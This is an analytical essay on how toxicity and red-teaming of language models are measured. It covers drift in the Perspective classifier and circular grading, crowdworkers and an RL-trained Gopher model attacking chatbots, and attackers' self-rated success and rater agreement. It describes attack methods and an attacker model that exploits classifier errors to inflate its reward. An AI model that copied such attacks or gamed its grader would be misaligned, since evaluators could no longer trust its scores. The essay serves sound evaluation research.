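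The two methods measured slightly different things, which may explain some of the gap. Perspective scored the continuation alone, whereas the readers saw the prompt and judged whether the continuation added to its toxicity. Perspective could give 0.8 to a continuation that merely matched the tone of an abusive prompt, while a reader who followed the instructions literally could rate it harmless. But the readers had the same instructions for every version of the model, so the wording does not explain why false positives became more common with stronger detoxification.

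Welbl and colleagues also found that the test's 20-token continuations can be too short to judge for toxicity, and that a hard cut-off can make a harmless word look vulgar, as when "assistant" is cut after three letters. Perspective's scores tended to match human judgments better when the continuations were longer.

They concluded that further reductions in the automatic score might not make a model less toxic to people. The numbers support that view, since a toxicity probability of 0.01 can correspond to as few as one flagged continuation in 2,500. A classifier that wrongly flags one harmless text in 1,000 would produce more flags than that through its errors alone. A developer who lowers the score further may therefore only be training the model to avoid the classifier's mistakes. The fall from 0.44 to 0.05 is much better evidence of improvement than a fall from 0.01 to 0.00.

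### Rescoring the same texts

Comparisons between models also assume that the classifier stays the same, but Perspective changed. In February 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the RealToxicityPrompts sentences with the API. The number of prompts that counted as toxic dropped from 21,744 in 2020 to 11,676, as about 10,000 fell below the threshold and 232 rose above it. The number of full sentences in the top quarter of the scale dropped from 25,000 to 5,228.

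Many of the largest changes look like corrections. The score for a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club whose name refers to cement, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for the opening of a sentence about arthropods fell from 0.84 to 0.11. Other scores rose because Perspective now detected several vulgar compounds and altered spellings that it had missed. Jigsaw had apparently improved its classifier, but a given score no longer meant what it had in 2020.

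This affected HELM, a Stanford University benchmark that ranked 37 models when Pozzobon and colleagues examined it. HELM took five continuations for each of 1,000 prompts and ranked models by toxic fraction, the share of continuations that Perspective flagged. It scored each model when the model joined the benchmark and did not update the score afterward. When the researchers rescored the stored texts in April 2023, 13 models' scores changed and 24 models changed rank, although the benchmark was only about six months old. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd (first place is the least toxic) because its toxic fraction fell from 10.7% to 9.0%.

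Such a small change could move a model 12 places because the models were so close together. After rescoring, the model in 17th place had a toxic fraction of 8.3% and the one in 34th place had 10.1%. The ranking suggested an order that the measurements could hardly support even with a stable classifier. The least toxic models kept their places, more or less. (Several of those came from Cohere, where the researchers worked.)

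Researchers who propose a way to detoxify a model often compare it with results copied from earlier papers. Later versions of Perspective generally gave lower scores, so a new method could look better simply because it was scored later. Pozzobon and colleagues found that UDDIA, a method from late 2022, fits this pattern. It had been compared with results from a 2021 paper. When they scored all the texts on the same date, UDDIA's expected maximum toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6%, but it compared less well with the older methods than before.

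They recommend that researchers publish the generated texts with the date of scoring and rescore older texts before comparing them with newer ones. For benchmarks, they suggest keeping a fixed control set and rescoring it whenever a new model is added. If the control scores have changed, the texts from every earlier model need rescoring.

### One tool as teacher, filter and examiner

Even a stable version of Perspective would have been a problematic measure, because researchers often used it both to build models and to evaluate them. Hartmann and colleagues describe a circular process in which developers label training data with Perspective scores, use those labels to steer a model away from toxic text, and then score the result with Perspective. RealToxicityPrompts had already followed most of this process. It used Perspective scores to select the sentences in its dataset, decide which prompts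 counted as toxic, and choose web pages clean enough for retraining GPT-2, and then used Perspective to measure how much the retraining had helped.

The danger is clearest in the extreme case where one classifier both filters and grades a model's output. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 continuations are toxic, and that the developer discards the 80 that the classifier detects. The same classifier then flags none of the rest, so the filtering appears completely successful even though 20 toxic texts remain. A second classifier that also catches 80% of toxic texts, but whose mistakes are unrelated to the first one's, would flag about 16 of those 20.

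Using Perspective to filter training data and then to score the model is less circular, since the model can still write things that its training data did not contain, but the side effects are harder to notice. If Perspective mistakes harmless documents about gay people for toxic ones, the filter removes them and the model learns less about the subject. The toxicity score then improves because the model writes fewer of the sentences that Perspective misjudges. Hartmann and colleagues argue that this improvement makes the filter's error look correct.

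Welbl and colleagues recognized this problem but addressed only part of it. They filtered the training data with Perspective because it matched the automatic test most closely. For the output filter, they trained a separate classifier so that they would not use Perspective both to select outputs and to score them. But they trained it on Civil Comments, a collection that Jigsaw researchers had published with toxicity labels. The two classifiers had therefore learned from similar judgments and probably made some of the same errors. The same applies to Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, which, according to Hartmann and colleagues, was trained on data from Jigsaw's public competitions.

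Using a different classifier therefore removes the circularity only if it makes different mistakes. Hartmann and colleagues call for a grader that is independent of the systems it evaluates, with a fixed version that others can run again. Until one exists, they recommend human labels where possible, or open classifiers that researchers have calibrated and report alongside human labels. Human readers are somewhat independent, and in both the OpenAI and the DeepMind study they confirmed that toxicity had fallen where the automatic scores showed a large drop. An improvement can therefore be real even if circular grading exaggerates it.

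People also need to read texts that a classifier scored as harmless to find what it missed, and they have to read many of them when toxic text is rare. If 2% of the low-scoring continuations are toxic, a random sample of 300 would contain about six. A researcher who found six could conclude only that the true share is probably between 1% and 4%, and would need a sample of about 1,200 to halve that uncertainty.

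## Classifiers trained on attacks against chatbots

Some replies can be judged only together with the message they answer. Dinan and colleagues give the example "Yes, you should definitely do it!", which is harmless encouragement in most conversations but a cruel answer to the question "Should I hurt myself?" Perspective scores each text by itself, so it would give the reply the same score in both cases. Researchers at Facebook, and later at DeepMind, therefore trained their own classifiers on conversations that people had deliberately steered towards offence.

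Chatbots are prone to this failure because they tend to go along with what users say. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) calls this the yea-sayer effect, or ELIZA effect, after an early chatbot that echoed users' words. A reply such as "I agree with you!" is harmless by itself but harmful when the user has said something hateful.

Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Safety of Conversational Models*, tested classifiers on a set of about 11,000 messages with replies, most of them from Reddit. The set contains only replies that look harmless by themselves, and about 45% of these become unsafe in view of the message before them. The researchers report F1, a figure that combines the true positive rate with precision, the share of flagged texts that really are harmful:

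F1 = 2 × precision × TPR ÷ (precision + TPR)

Perspective's F1 on the unsafe replies was 11.5% when it received only the reply, while random guessing would have reached 48.1%. The researchers had chosen replies that were undetectable in isolation, so this result doesn't measure how common such replies are. When they gave Perspective the message and the reply as one text, F1 on the unsafe replies rose to 57.7%, but F1 on the harmless replies fell from 70.2% to 58.8%. Perspective was probably reacting to toxic words in the users' messages. If so, it would also flag polite replies to insults.

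People find these cases difficult too. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between annotators was 0.50 for replies that might offend the user and only 0.24 for replies that might ignore a risk to the user's health.

### People against a classifier

In 2019 Dinan and colleagues paid crowdworkers to find messages that fooled a classifier, in order to make it more robust. They started with a classifier trained on Wikipedia comments, which had an F1 of 83% on comments of the same kind. The workers tried to write messages that they considered offensive but that the classifier would label safe. The researchers defined an offensive message as one that people should not send to a new online acquaintance in a friendly chat. Workers could earn five points per session and had two tries at each point.

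After collecting 1,000 successful messages, the researchers retrained the classifier on them and asked workers to beat both the new version and the original. They repeated this until they had three rounds of messages. The average score fell from 4.56 points in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. The original classifier had done well on ordinary comments but was easy to evade, and retraining helped considerably.

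By the third round, only 1.2% of the workers' messages contained profanity, compared with 18.2% in a set of offensive messages written without trying to evade a classifier. The workers also used the word "not" more often and turned to figures of speech and to insults that require some knowledge of the world to understand. A classifier trained on the evasive messages reached an F1 of 67.6% on messages of that kind, while one trained on the equally large comparison set reached only 41.8%.

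The game rewarded workers only for offensive messages that the classifier missed, so retraining corrected those errors but not the harmless messages it wrongly flagged. On the Wikipedia comments, the true positive rate rose from 82% to 86% over the three rounds, while precision fell from 85% to 71%. The share of flags that were false alarms therefore nearly doubled, from 15% to 29%.

For a fourth round, the researchers showed workers part of a friendly conversation and asked for an offensive next line. The average score went back up to 2.89, although the workers faced the best classifier so far. They could now be offensive with fewer and milder words. When a person in one conversation said they loved to read, a worker replied that reading the menu doesn't count. A classifier trained on these examples had an F1 of 66.4% with the conversation and 59.0% without it. A simpler model that averages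 the words of its input did worse with the conversation than without it, so extra text helps only a classifier that can relate the reply to what came before.

### People against a chatbot

All the offensive messages in that study came from people. Xu and colleagues instead had crowdworkers attack chatbots, most of them versions of Facebook's BlenderBot. In each 14-turn conversation, a crowdworker tried to goad one chatbot into unsafe replies and guessed how many people would object to each reply. Three other people then checked these labels. The resulting Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset contains 5,784 conversations and 78,874 messages. About 40% of the messages are offensive, and chatbots wrote a third of those.

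The workers' instructions affected how often their attacks worked. Many workers began by swearing at the chatbot, which existing classifiers could already detect. When the researchers suggested asking open questions about sensitive topics instead, the workers' messages became less offensive and the chatbots' replies became more offensive. Offensive messages still drew offensive replies more often, about a third of the time compared with 12.9% for inoffensive messages. Workers also succeeded more often later in a conversation, probably because they had found that chatbot's weak points.

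The guesses about the population make it possible to see how much a success rate depends on whose objection counts. In a separate test, the researchers had chatbots continue 180 of these conversations and asked three people to judge each reply. For BlenderBot without any safety measures, the results were:

| Judgment of the reply | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Safe | 55.0% |
| Unsafe to fewer than 10% of people | 18.3% |
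| Unsafe to fewer than half | 14.4% |
| Unsafe to more than half | 12.2% |

The attacks succeeded 45% of the time if any objection is enough, and 12% of the time if most people would have to object. These figures rest on guesses about public opinion by annotators who all lived in the United States, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that relying on consensus can miss offence to minorities. The guesses distinguish messages that some people would object to from messages that most people would, which a yes-or-no label does not. The classifier trained on the data learned only to separate offensive messages from safe ones, so it lost this distinction.

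That classifier had an F1 of 80.8% on offensive messages in held-out conversations from the same collection, compared with 61.5% for the best classifier trained on other data. Most of the gain came from training on the attacks rather than from seeing the context, since a version that received each message without the conversation still reached 78.3%. Many of the offensive messages must therefore have been recognisable by themselves, and a classifier could learn to detect them without learning how a reply relates to a question. Sun and colleagues suggest that this is why the classifier's F1 was only 61.8% on their replies. A classifier that they trained on similar examples reached 84.7%.

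The classifier was very effective as a filter. When BlenderBot changed the subject each time the classifier flagged a message, people judged 94.4% of its replies safe. Xu and colleagues used human judges for this test to avoid grading the chatbot with its own filter.

Google collected similar data for its LaMDA chatbot. The instructions in *LaMDA* (2022) told people to try to provoke an unsafe reply at every exchange and to press a thumbs-down button when they got one. They could consult a written description of unsafe replies and could choose a reason for the thumbs-down, such as misinformation or unfair bias.

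### A language model as the attacker

Perez and colleagues replaced the human attackers with a language model and the human judges with a classifier. One copy of Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model, wrote questions, and another, set up as a chatbot, answered them. A smaller Gopher with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue data, then estimated the probability that each answer was offensive. The researchers counted an answer as a successful attack if that probability was at least 0.5. Automating both roles let them test half a million questions. To detect leaks of private data, they used pattern matching instead of the classifier.

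They rejected Perspective and similar classifiers because, they write, these did not take the conversation into account and had poor accuracy on this task. They give no figures for the comparison. Their own classifier performed as follows beside the earlier one:

| Offensive-reply classifier | Parameters | Accuracy | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 0.6 billion | 85.1% | 80.8% | 93.0% |
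| Perez and colleagues | 1.4 billion | 84.5% | 87.5% | 92.4% |

Perez and colleagues preferred their classifier for its much higher F1, but this advantage is probably not real. A classifier with an accuracy of 84.5% would have to correctly flag 54% of all messages as offensive to reach an F1 of 87.5% on offensive messages, but only 36% of the messages in the published test set are offensive. The 87.5% is most likely the F1 on safe messages. In that case, the F1 on offensive messages was about 80%, and the two classifiers were about equally good. Their accuracy and AUC (the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen offensive message above a randomly chosen safe one) also suggest this.

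The classifier had also learned to expect offence in odd-numbered turns, because a person always spoke first in the training data and people were 3.5 times as likely as chatbots to be offensive. It flagged 3.5 times as many of the attacker's questions as of the chatbot's replies. When the researchers put "Hello" in front of each question, which moved the question to an even-numbered turn, the number of flagged questions fell by a factor of 3.5. They caught this error because the result looked strange, but a similar error that produced plausible numbers would have been much harder to notice.

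They tried four ways of producing questions:

- In the zero-shot method, the attacker simply continued the text "List of questions to ask someone:", with no examples to imitate.
- In the few-shot method, the list already contained five zero-shot questions, chosen mostly from those with high-scoring replies. A question whose reply scored 0.9 was about 3,000 times as likely to be chosen as one whose reply scored 0.1.
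- For supervised learning, the researchers trained the attacker further on the zero-shot questions that had succeeded.
- For reinforcement learning, they rewarded the attacker according to the classifier's score and adjusted it to write more of the questions that earned high rewards.

The classifier flagged 18,444 of the chatbot's replies to the 500,000 zero-shot questions. For comparison, the researchers also gave the chatbot 2,598 opening questions by human attackers from the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue data.

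| Source of the questions | Replies flagged as offensive | Questions flagged as offensive | Similarity of the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 2.3% | 42.3 |
| Few-shot | 7.7% | 7.1% | 44.3 |
| Supervised learning | 8.7% | 9.0% | 49.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, strong penalty | 13.9% | 13.5% | 51.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, medium penalty | 27.7% | 19.5% | 79.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, weak penalty | 42.3% | 18.9% | 84.4 |
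| Human attackers | 11.7% | 35.6% | 48.5 |

The last column gives Self-BLEU, which measures how much wording a question shares with others from the same source. The penalty discourages the attacker from drifting from the kind of text it wrote before reinforcement learning.

The comparison with people is less favourable to the automatic methods than it looks, because the human attackers had written their questions for other chatbots and had 14 turns in which to adapt. In this comparison they got a single fixed question each, whereas reinforcement learning adapted the automatic attacker to the chatbot being tested. People also relied much more on offensive questions than the zero-shot attacker did, which mostly asked innocent ones. Of the 100 noun phrases most strongly associated with flagged replies, 37 did not occur in the human-made data.

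### How many of the 18,444 replies were offensive

The classifier's error rates on the test data do not apply to the zero-shot replies. If the F1 figure describes the safe messages, the classifier caught about 83% of the offensive messages in the test set and wrongly flagged about 15% of the safe ones. At that rate, it would have flagged about 15% of the chatbot's replies even if none had been offensive. It flagged only 3.7%, so its false positive rate on these replies must have been 3.7% or less. This is plausible because a harmless line in the middle of a hostile conversation is harder to classify than an answer to a question about someone's dream job.

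For illustration, assume a true positive rate of 85% and a false positive rate of 2%. Neither figure was measured on these replies. The formula for the observed rate, run backwards, gives

true rate = (3.7% − 2%) ÷ (85% − 2%) ≈ 2%

About 10,200 of the 500,000 replies would then be offensive. The classifier would have caught 8,600 of them, missed about 1,500, and wrongly flagged 9,800 harmless replies, so more than half of the 18,444 flags would be false positives.

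If the false positive rate was 0.5%, only about 13% of the flags would be wrong, but at 3% about 81% would be. A person could have narrowed this range in an afternoon by labelling a few hundred flagged replies chosen at random. The classifier flagged 18,444 replies, but without such a sample, the number of offensive replies could be well below that or slightly above it.

The examples that Perez and colleagues print show that many replies were clearly offensive. The chatbot called users idiots, swore at them and made sexual remarks. But one of the replies that the classifier scored as most likely to be offensive says that the world would be better off if someone had killed Hitler as a baby, a view that many readers, though not all, would find unobjectionable.

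### What optimising against a classifier finds

Reinforcement learning produced the highest success rate and the least varied questions. The reward for a question was −log(1 − r), where r is the classifier's probability that the reply is offensive. Raising r from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the reward from 0.7 to 2.3, and raising it to 0.99 increases the reward to 4.6. Training therefore strongly favored repeating any question that reliably led to a high r.

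With the weakest penalty, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", and most were variations on what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. The 42.3% in the table is therefore largely the success rate of one question asked in many forms, not the share of all conversations in which the chatbot is offensive. The rate might fall sharply if a developer fixed this one weakness.

It is also unclear how serious the weakness was. The classifier flagged 46.3% of the zero-shot replies that mentioned invisibility. In one printed example, the chatbot chooses invisibility as its superpower because it is useful for spying on people. A reader might find that creepy or see it as an ordinary answer to an icebreaker question.

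The attacker receives the same reward whether the chatbot has said something offensive or the classifier has made a mistake. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 40% of harmless replies on some topic. An attacker that finds this topic and asks only about it will achieve a 40% success rate against a chatbot that never says anything offensive. The correction formula does not solve this problem, because optimisation changes the replies and therefore the classifier's error rates. With the assumed rates of 85% and 2%, only about 2% of the flags in the strongest setting would be wrong, but those rates are least credible where the attacker has been searching for high scores.

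*Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) optimised prompts to make GPT-3 produce text that a classifier would label as commonly known to be false. The resulting prompts were strings of obscenities, and the model responded with incoherent abuse. The classifier labelled this output as false, but a second classifier, trained on different data, did not.

Srivastava, Ahuja and Mukku (2023), in *No Offense Taken*, repeated the DeepMind experiment with small public models, using GPT-2 to attack BlenderBot and Facebook's classifier to judge the replies. Their best attacker's questions drew flagged replies 68.9% of the time, compared with 1.7% for zero-shot questions, but 83% of its questions contained the same sexual word. That word was already common in the few-shot questions they had used to train the attacker. When they started from the more varied zero-shot questions instead, reinforcement learning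 reached only 4.2%. They concluded that an attacker whose questions focus on sexual content is useless for finding other faults, such as racial prejudice.

The penalty in the DeepMind study was meant to limit this collapse, and at its strongest it largely did. The questions were then about as varied as the human attackers' and drew a similar share of flagged replies. Perez and colleagues also grouped the successful questions by wording and examined phrases that recurred in flagged replies. This allowed them to trace a joke about dyslexic people to 546 copies in Gopher's training text, which a developer can delete regardless of the classifier's false positive rate.

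In a further experiment, the two models held 4,000 whole conversations for each method. The share of flagged replies rose as the hostile conversations went on, and a reply was more likely to be flagged if earlier ones had been. The researchers infer that offensive replies lead to more offensive replies and that a chatbot should end such conversations early. The printed conversations show the chatbot becoming ruder, but part of the measured rise could come from the classifier, which scores each reply together with the earlier turns and may rate a neutral remark as more offensive when it follows several insults.

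### Did the chatbot speak worse of majority groups?

Perez and colleagues also looked for groups that the chatbot discussed more offensively than others. They had the attacker generate group names, starting from a list of 31, and questions with a blank for the name. They then asked the chatbot the same questions about each group and compared the shares of flagged replies. White men, cis white women and Caucasians had high shares, while Jainists, Sufi Muslims and people with strong moral values had low ones. They attribute this to the chatbot's hand-written instructions, which describe it as respectful and inclusive and seem to have made it more protective of minorities.

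One printed example fits that explanation. When asked why Japanese-Americans were scum, the chatbot called the question disrespectful and praised them. But the shares would also differ if the names of some groups made the classifier more likely to flag a reply. Suppose that 10% of the replies about each of two groups are offensive, and that the classifier catches 85% of these for each group. If it also wrongly flags 2% of the harmless replies about the first group and 10% of those about the second, it will flag 10.3% of all replies about the first group and 17.5% of those about the second. The chatbot would then appear to be biased against the second group, even though its replies about both groups are offensive equally often.

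Classifiers of abusive language often react to identity terms. The best-known errors of this kind raise the scores of text that mentions minority groups. Such errors would have weakened the pattern that the researchers found, which makes the pattern somewhat more believable. But those errors come from other classifiers, and this one was trained on conversations in which people used group names to provoke a chatbot. The researchers report no error rates for separate groups. A simple test would have been to swap the group names in replies that people had judged harmless and see whether the scores changed.

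The definition of offence is also a problem here, because the generated groups included Nazis, "stupid people", people who like brunch, and gnomes. When asked why Nazis were scum, the chatbot answered that they had killed millions of innocent people.

After noting that many of the generated groups were unhelpful, Perez and colleagues recommend using the method only to find possible harmful biases for people to review. This is reasonable for a developer who wants a list of faults to fix, because reviewers can discard the false alarms. It does not support the comparison between groups, because a group with few flagged replies may get no review. To establish that the chatbot treats white men worse than Sufi Muslims, people would have to label random samples of the replies about both groups, including replies that the classifier had passed as safe.

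## Attackers' own ratings of their success

The most direct way to learn whether an attack worked is to ask the person who made it. Between November 2021 and June 2022, Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic had 324 crowdworkers in the United States make 38,961 attacks on an AI assistant and rate their own success after each one. Attackers know what each attack was for, which is information a classifier doesn't have, but their ratings depend on what each of them counts as bad.

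### The task

Each attacker wrote a short description of the planned attack, then talked with the assistant about a single topic, usually for one to four turns. The instructions listed some sample topics and discouraged obvious profanity, but attackers otherwise chose their own methods. At every turn, the attacker chose between two replies, which doubled the number of chances to catch a bad one.

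In the closing question, attackers rated their success from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). The researchers also tried asking how harmful and how actionable the replies were, but saw no clear signal in the answers and left them out.

Attackers had to decide for themselves what counted as harm, which probably affected both what they tried and how they rated it. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) had a language model carry out 22,500 attacks under 45 versions of real red-teaming instructions, including Anthropic's. The same judge assessed all the attacks, and they succeeded less often when the instructions defined harm explicitly.

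### Four kinds of assistant

One of four kinds of model produced the assistant's replies, and attackers did not know which:

- The **plain language model** saw one example conversation, which was enough to make it answer like a chatbot. It served as the baseline.
- The **prompted model** had 14 example conversations in which an assistant was helpful, honest and harmless. The researchers then trained it to behave as if the examples were always present, so that they did not take up space in each conversation.
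- The **rejection sampling** model wrote 16 replies with the prompted model, ranked them with a preference model and showed the attacker the two least harmful.
- The **RLHF** model was a prompted model after further training to write replies that the preference model scored highly.

Each kind came in three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. The number of attacks on each was:

| Parameters | Plain | Prompted | Rejection sampling | RLHF |
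|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | 1,151 | 2,044 | 1,445 | 2,498 |
| 13 billion | 2,587 | 2,174 | 1,263 | 2,292 |
| 52 billion | 1,414 | 17,739 | 1,273 | 3,081 |

The largest prompted model received so many attacks because the researchers used them to train the preference model.

Rejection sampling makes a model much harder to attack. Suppose that half of a model's replies to a question are harmful. An attacker who sees two ordinary replies will find a harmful one 75% of the time. If the attacker sees only the best two of 16 replies, and the preference model ranks them perfectly, a harmful reply appears only when at least 15 of the 16 are harmful, which happens about once in 4,000 tries. Successful attacks on this model must therefore come mostly from questions that nearly always draw a harmful reply, or from replies that the preference model misjudges.

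### What the attackers reported

The ratings had two peaks, a higher one at 0 and a lower one at 4, and Ganguli and colleagues put the share of successful attacks at about 35%. When most ratings lie at the ends of a scale, the choice of cutoff has less effect on the success rate. Wan and colleagues saw this with automated judges. One judge scored replies from 1 to 5, and the success rate was 4.6% when counting scores of 3 or more as successes but 1.3% when counting only 5s. Another judge's scores clustered at 0 and 10, and the success rate stayed between 5.6% and 6.2% at every cutoff they tried.

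The 35% is an average over twelve models, and 46% of the attacks were on one of them, the largest prompted model. The average would probably have been lower with more attacks on the rejection sampling models, because attackers rated themselves least successful against those. The researchers think these models were often harmless because they were evasive.

Attackers rated themselves about equally successful against the plain and the prompted models. This surprised the researchers, whose earlier tests with RealToxicityPrompts had found that the 14 examples in the prompt made a model less toxic. They suggest that that dataset's fixed openings are less adversarial than a person in conversation.

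The self-ratings also showed no clear trend with model size, whereas harmlessness scores of the same attacks indicated that RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew. This may be because attackers adjusted their expectations to each model. After three polite refusals, an attacker might rate a mild slip 3 when they would have rated the same slip 1 in a ruder model. That would make the models look more alike than they are, but nobody has tested whether it happened.

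### How far reviewers agreed

To see how much the verdict depended on the person giving it, the researchers took 500 random attacks on the largest prompted model and 500 on the largest RLHF model. Three reviewers read each transcript and rated the attacker's success on the same scale, so every attack had four ratings. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

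kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of pairs of raters who gave the same verdict. Chance agreement is the share that would match if raters drew their verdicts at random from all the verdicts in the sample. In an invented example, three people rate four transcripts, and ratings of 3 or more count as successes.

| Transcript | Ratings | Matching pairs, full scale | Matching pairs, success or failure |
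|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 0 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| B | 0, 0, 1 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| C | 3, 4, 4 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| D | 1, 4, 4 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

On the full scale, 6 of the 12 pairs match, so observed agreement is 50%. The twelve ratings are five 0s, two 1s, one 3 and four 4s. The squares of their shares add up to a chance agreement of 31.9%, so kappa is (50 − 31.9) ÷ (100 − 31.9), or 0.27. Merging the ratings into two verdicts makes 10 of the 12 pairs match (83.3%). Chance agreement also rises, to 51.4%, because there are fewer possible verdicts, but kappa still rises to 0.66.

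Merging helps in this example because Fleiss's kappa treats a 3 and a 4 as a complete disagreement, the same as a 0 and a 4. If most disagreements are one step apart and on the same side of the cutoff, merging removes them. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), annotators who differed on a four-point scale of harm were usually one category apart, and their kappa was 0.55 after merging. But merging may not help if the ratings fall on either side of the cutoff, as a 2 and a 3 would under Anthropic's.

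Among the attacker and the three reviewers, kappa was 0.32 on the full scale and 0.49 after the ratings were merged into success or failure. Among the reviewers alone, it was 0.55. Ganguli and colleagues call this "poor to fair agreement". A common rule of thumb classes 0.49 and 0.55 as moderate, but such labels are arbitrary, and the share of matching verdicts is more useful. If 35% of the verdicts were successes, two raters would agree 54.5% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.49 would mean that they agreed about 77% of the time.

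Leaving out the attacker seems to change agreement little, partly because only half of the six pairs among four raters include the attacker. If kappa averages 0.55 for the three pairs of reviewers and 0.49 for all six pairs, it must average about 0.43 for the three pairs with the attacker, assuming that attackers and reviewers called roughly the same share of attacks successful. If that share was 35%, an attacker and a reviewer would agree on about 74% of transcripts and two reviewers on about 80%. Some of that gap may come from the chat channel where reviewers could discuss examples with each other and with the researchers. Kappa does not show the direction of a disagreement, so the attackers' ratings could have been too high or too low.

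Kappa also depends on the material being rated. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people agreed on 92.6% of their verdicts about models' replies, but their kappa was only 0.66 because most replies were harmless, which made chance agreement high. One of them marked 161 replies as harmful and the other 103, so a success rate based on the first person's verdicts would be more than 50% higher. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), 17 people rated replies from four models. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.82 for OpenAI's GPT-4o but 0.53 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A single kappa for prompted and RLHF models together could hide a similar difference.

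### What an attacker can and cannot judge

Attackers know what they were trying to make the model say, which matters most when a reply looks innocent. When the invented user asked whether pensioners were no better than furniture and the model replied "Pretty much", he knew that this was the answer he had been working towards. A reviewer who skims the transcript could miss it.

Attackers also have a stake in the result, since they grade their own work when they answer the closing question. Anthropic paid most of them a fixed amount for each set of five conversations, so they earned nothing extra for a high rating, but they might still have wanted to appear competent.

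Two later events compared attackers' claims with outside verdicts. At a public red-teaming contest at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023, graders accepted 2,702 of 6,384 submissions, or 42%, according to the counts in *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*. The same slides give an acceptance rate of 45.39%, perhaps because that figure excludes some submissions from the total. Contestants may have submitted doubtful cases in the hope that a grader would accept them, so they did not necessarily believe all the claims that graders rejected.

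The other event, described in *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024), was a competition to make image generators produce unsafe pictures from innocent-looking prompts. Participants labelled the harm in each picture they submitted, and five trained raters then labelled it independently.

| Harm in the picture | Participants' labels | At least one rater | At least three raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit | 821 | 828 | 769 |
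| Violent or graphic | 322 | 386 | 214 |
| Stereotypes and bias | 407 | 150 | 3 |

The columns are separate totals, so they do not show how often raters confirmed a participant's label, but a majority of raters can have confirmed at most 3 of the 407 claims of stereotyping. Dishonesty is unlikely to explain the gap, because participants earned points only when raters judged a picture unsafe. The organisers suspect that people's backgrounds affect what they recognise as a stereotype, and the 14 raters were probably a less varied group than the participants. The raters may have missed real stereotypes that the participants saw. The totals were much closer for nudity and violence, which require less interpretation.

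Attackers may also misjudge technical answers. Some of Anthropic's attackers asked for instructions for making a bomb or methamphetamine, and the researchers did not know whether these attackers could tell a working recipe from a useless one. An attacker who receives a confident but useless answer may give it a 4. Similarly, some attackers tried to extract private information, and the assistant gave at least one address that did not exist.

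Reviewers without the relevant knowledge make the same mistakes, so a high kappa among them would not show that their ratings were correct. Wan and colleagues found this problem when one of them labelled replies by hand. Someone who programs can judge whether code would work, but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country. They advise researchers to report their annotators' expertise. Ganguli and colleagues suggest letting attackers flag the conversations that need an expert, or asking specialist organisations to carry out attacks that require expertise.

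### Fifty people and their templates

About 50 of the 324 workers supplied roughly 80% of the attacks, or more than 600 each on average. The overall success rate therefore mostly reflects the skill and standards of those workers.

Some workers also reused a template, asking for an insulting term starting with a given letter for one group after another. Paying per set rewards speed, and reusing a template saves time. Many recorded successes may therefore come from a single fault, as with the DeepMind attacker's repeated questions about invisibility.

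To address some of these concerns, the researchers fitted a statistical model that predicts an attack's rating from the size and type of assistant. The model includes a separate baseline for each attacker, which accounts for differences in both skill and generosity in rating. It also adjusts for the crowdwork platform and for how harmful the attacker's plan was, as scored by the preference model. The differences between the assistants remained after these adjustments, and a similar analysis of the harmlessness scores did not change the main results either.

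These controls matter because attackers cannot have been assigned to assistants fully at random over the whole period. The rejection sampling and RLHF models depended on data from attacks on the prompted model, so some of those attacks must have come first. The workers who attacked the later models may have had more practice, and a fixed baseline for each worker does not adjust for that. Nor does it correct for attackers who rate their own success more generously when facing a difficult model. The preference model's score for the attacker's plan is a weak control, because that model was trained on assistants' replies rather than on people's descriptions of attacks.

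The comparison between kinds of assistant is therefore more credible than the 35% figure. An attacker who overrates every attack by one point raises the figures for all the assistants they attack. The personal baseline removes most of this effect, but the analysis does not show whether 35% is the right level.

### Disagreement in larger and better-defined studies

A low kappa among four people could result from a vague question or too few raters. Later studies used clearer questions and more raters, and people still disagreed.

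For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States rate the last reply in each of 350 conversations in which someone had tried to provoke a Google chatbot. Raters answered 16 specific questions about harm, bias, misinformation and other faults, and a single "yes" counted as a rating of unsafe. After removing 19 careless raters, the researchers compared the majority's verdict with a safety expert's. The two differed on 34% of the conversations. Only the expert considered 30% of the conversations unsafe, and only the majority considered the other 4% unsafe.

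Small panels hide much of this disagreement. If 40% of people would call a reply unsafe, the majority of a randomly chosen panel of three will do so about 35% of the time, so whether the reply counts as a success depends largely on who is on the panel. Aroyo and colleagues could not fully separate sincere disagreement from careless rating, so some of the spread in their data is probably error.

In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind gave attackers a specific rule to make the chatbot break. Two other people then rated on a four-point scale whether it had broken the rule. If their ratings were at least two points apart, a third person read their reasons and added another rating. Medical professionals and fact-checkers handled the conversations that needed their expertise. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.50 on the full scale and 0.47 with points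 on the scale merged. Alpha can count close ratings as partial agreement, which may explain why merging did not raise it.

Even with the rule defined, raters disagreed over whether a fictional story containing stereotypes broke it. Some also blamed the attacker when a chatbot gave in only after a long effort. This is awkward for red teaming, because an attacker would call that outcome a success.

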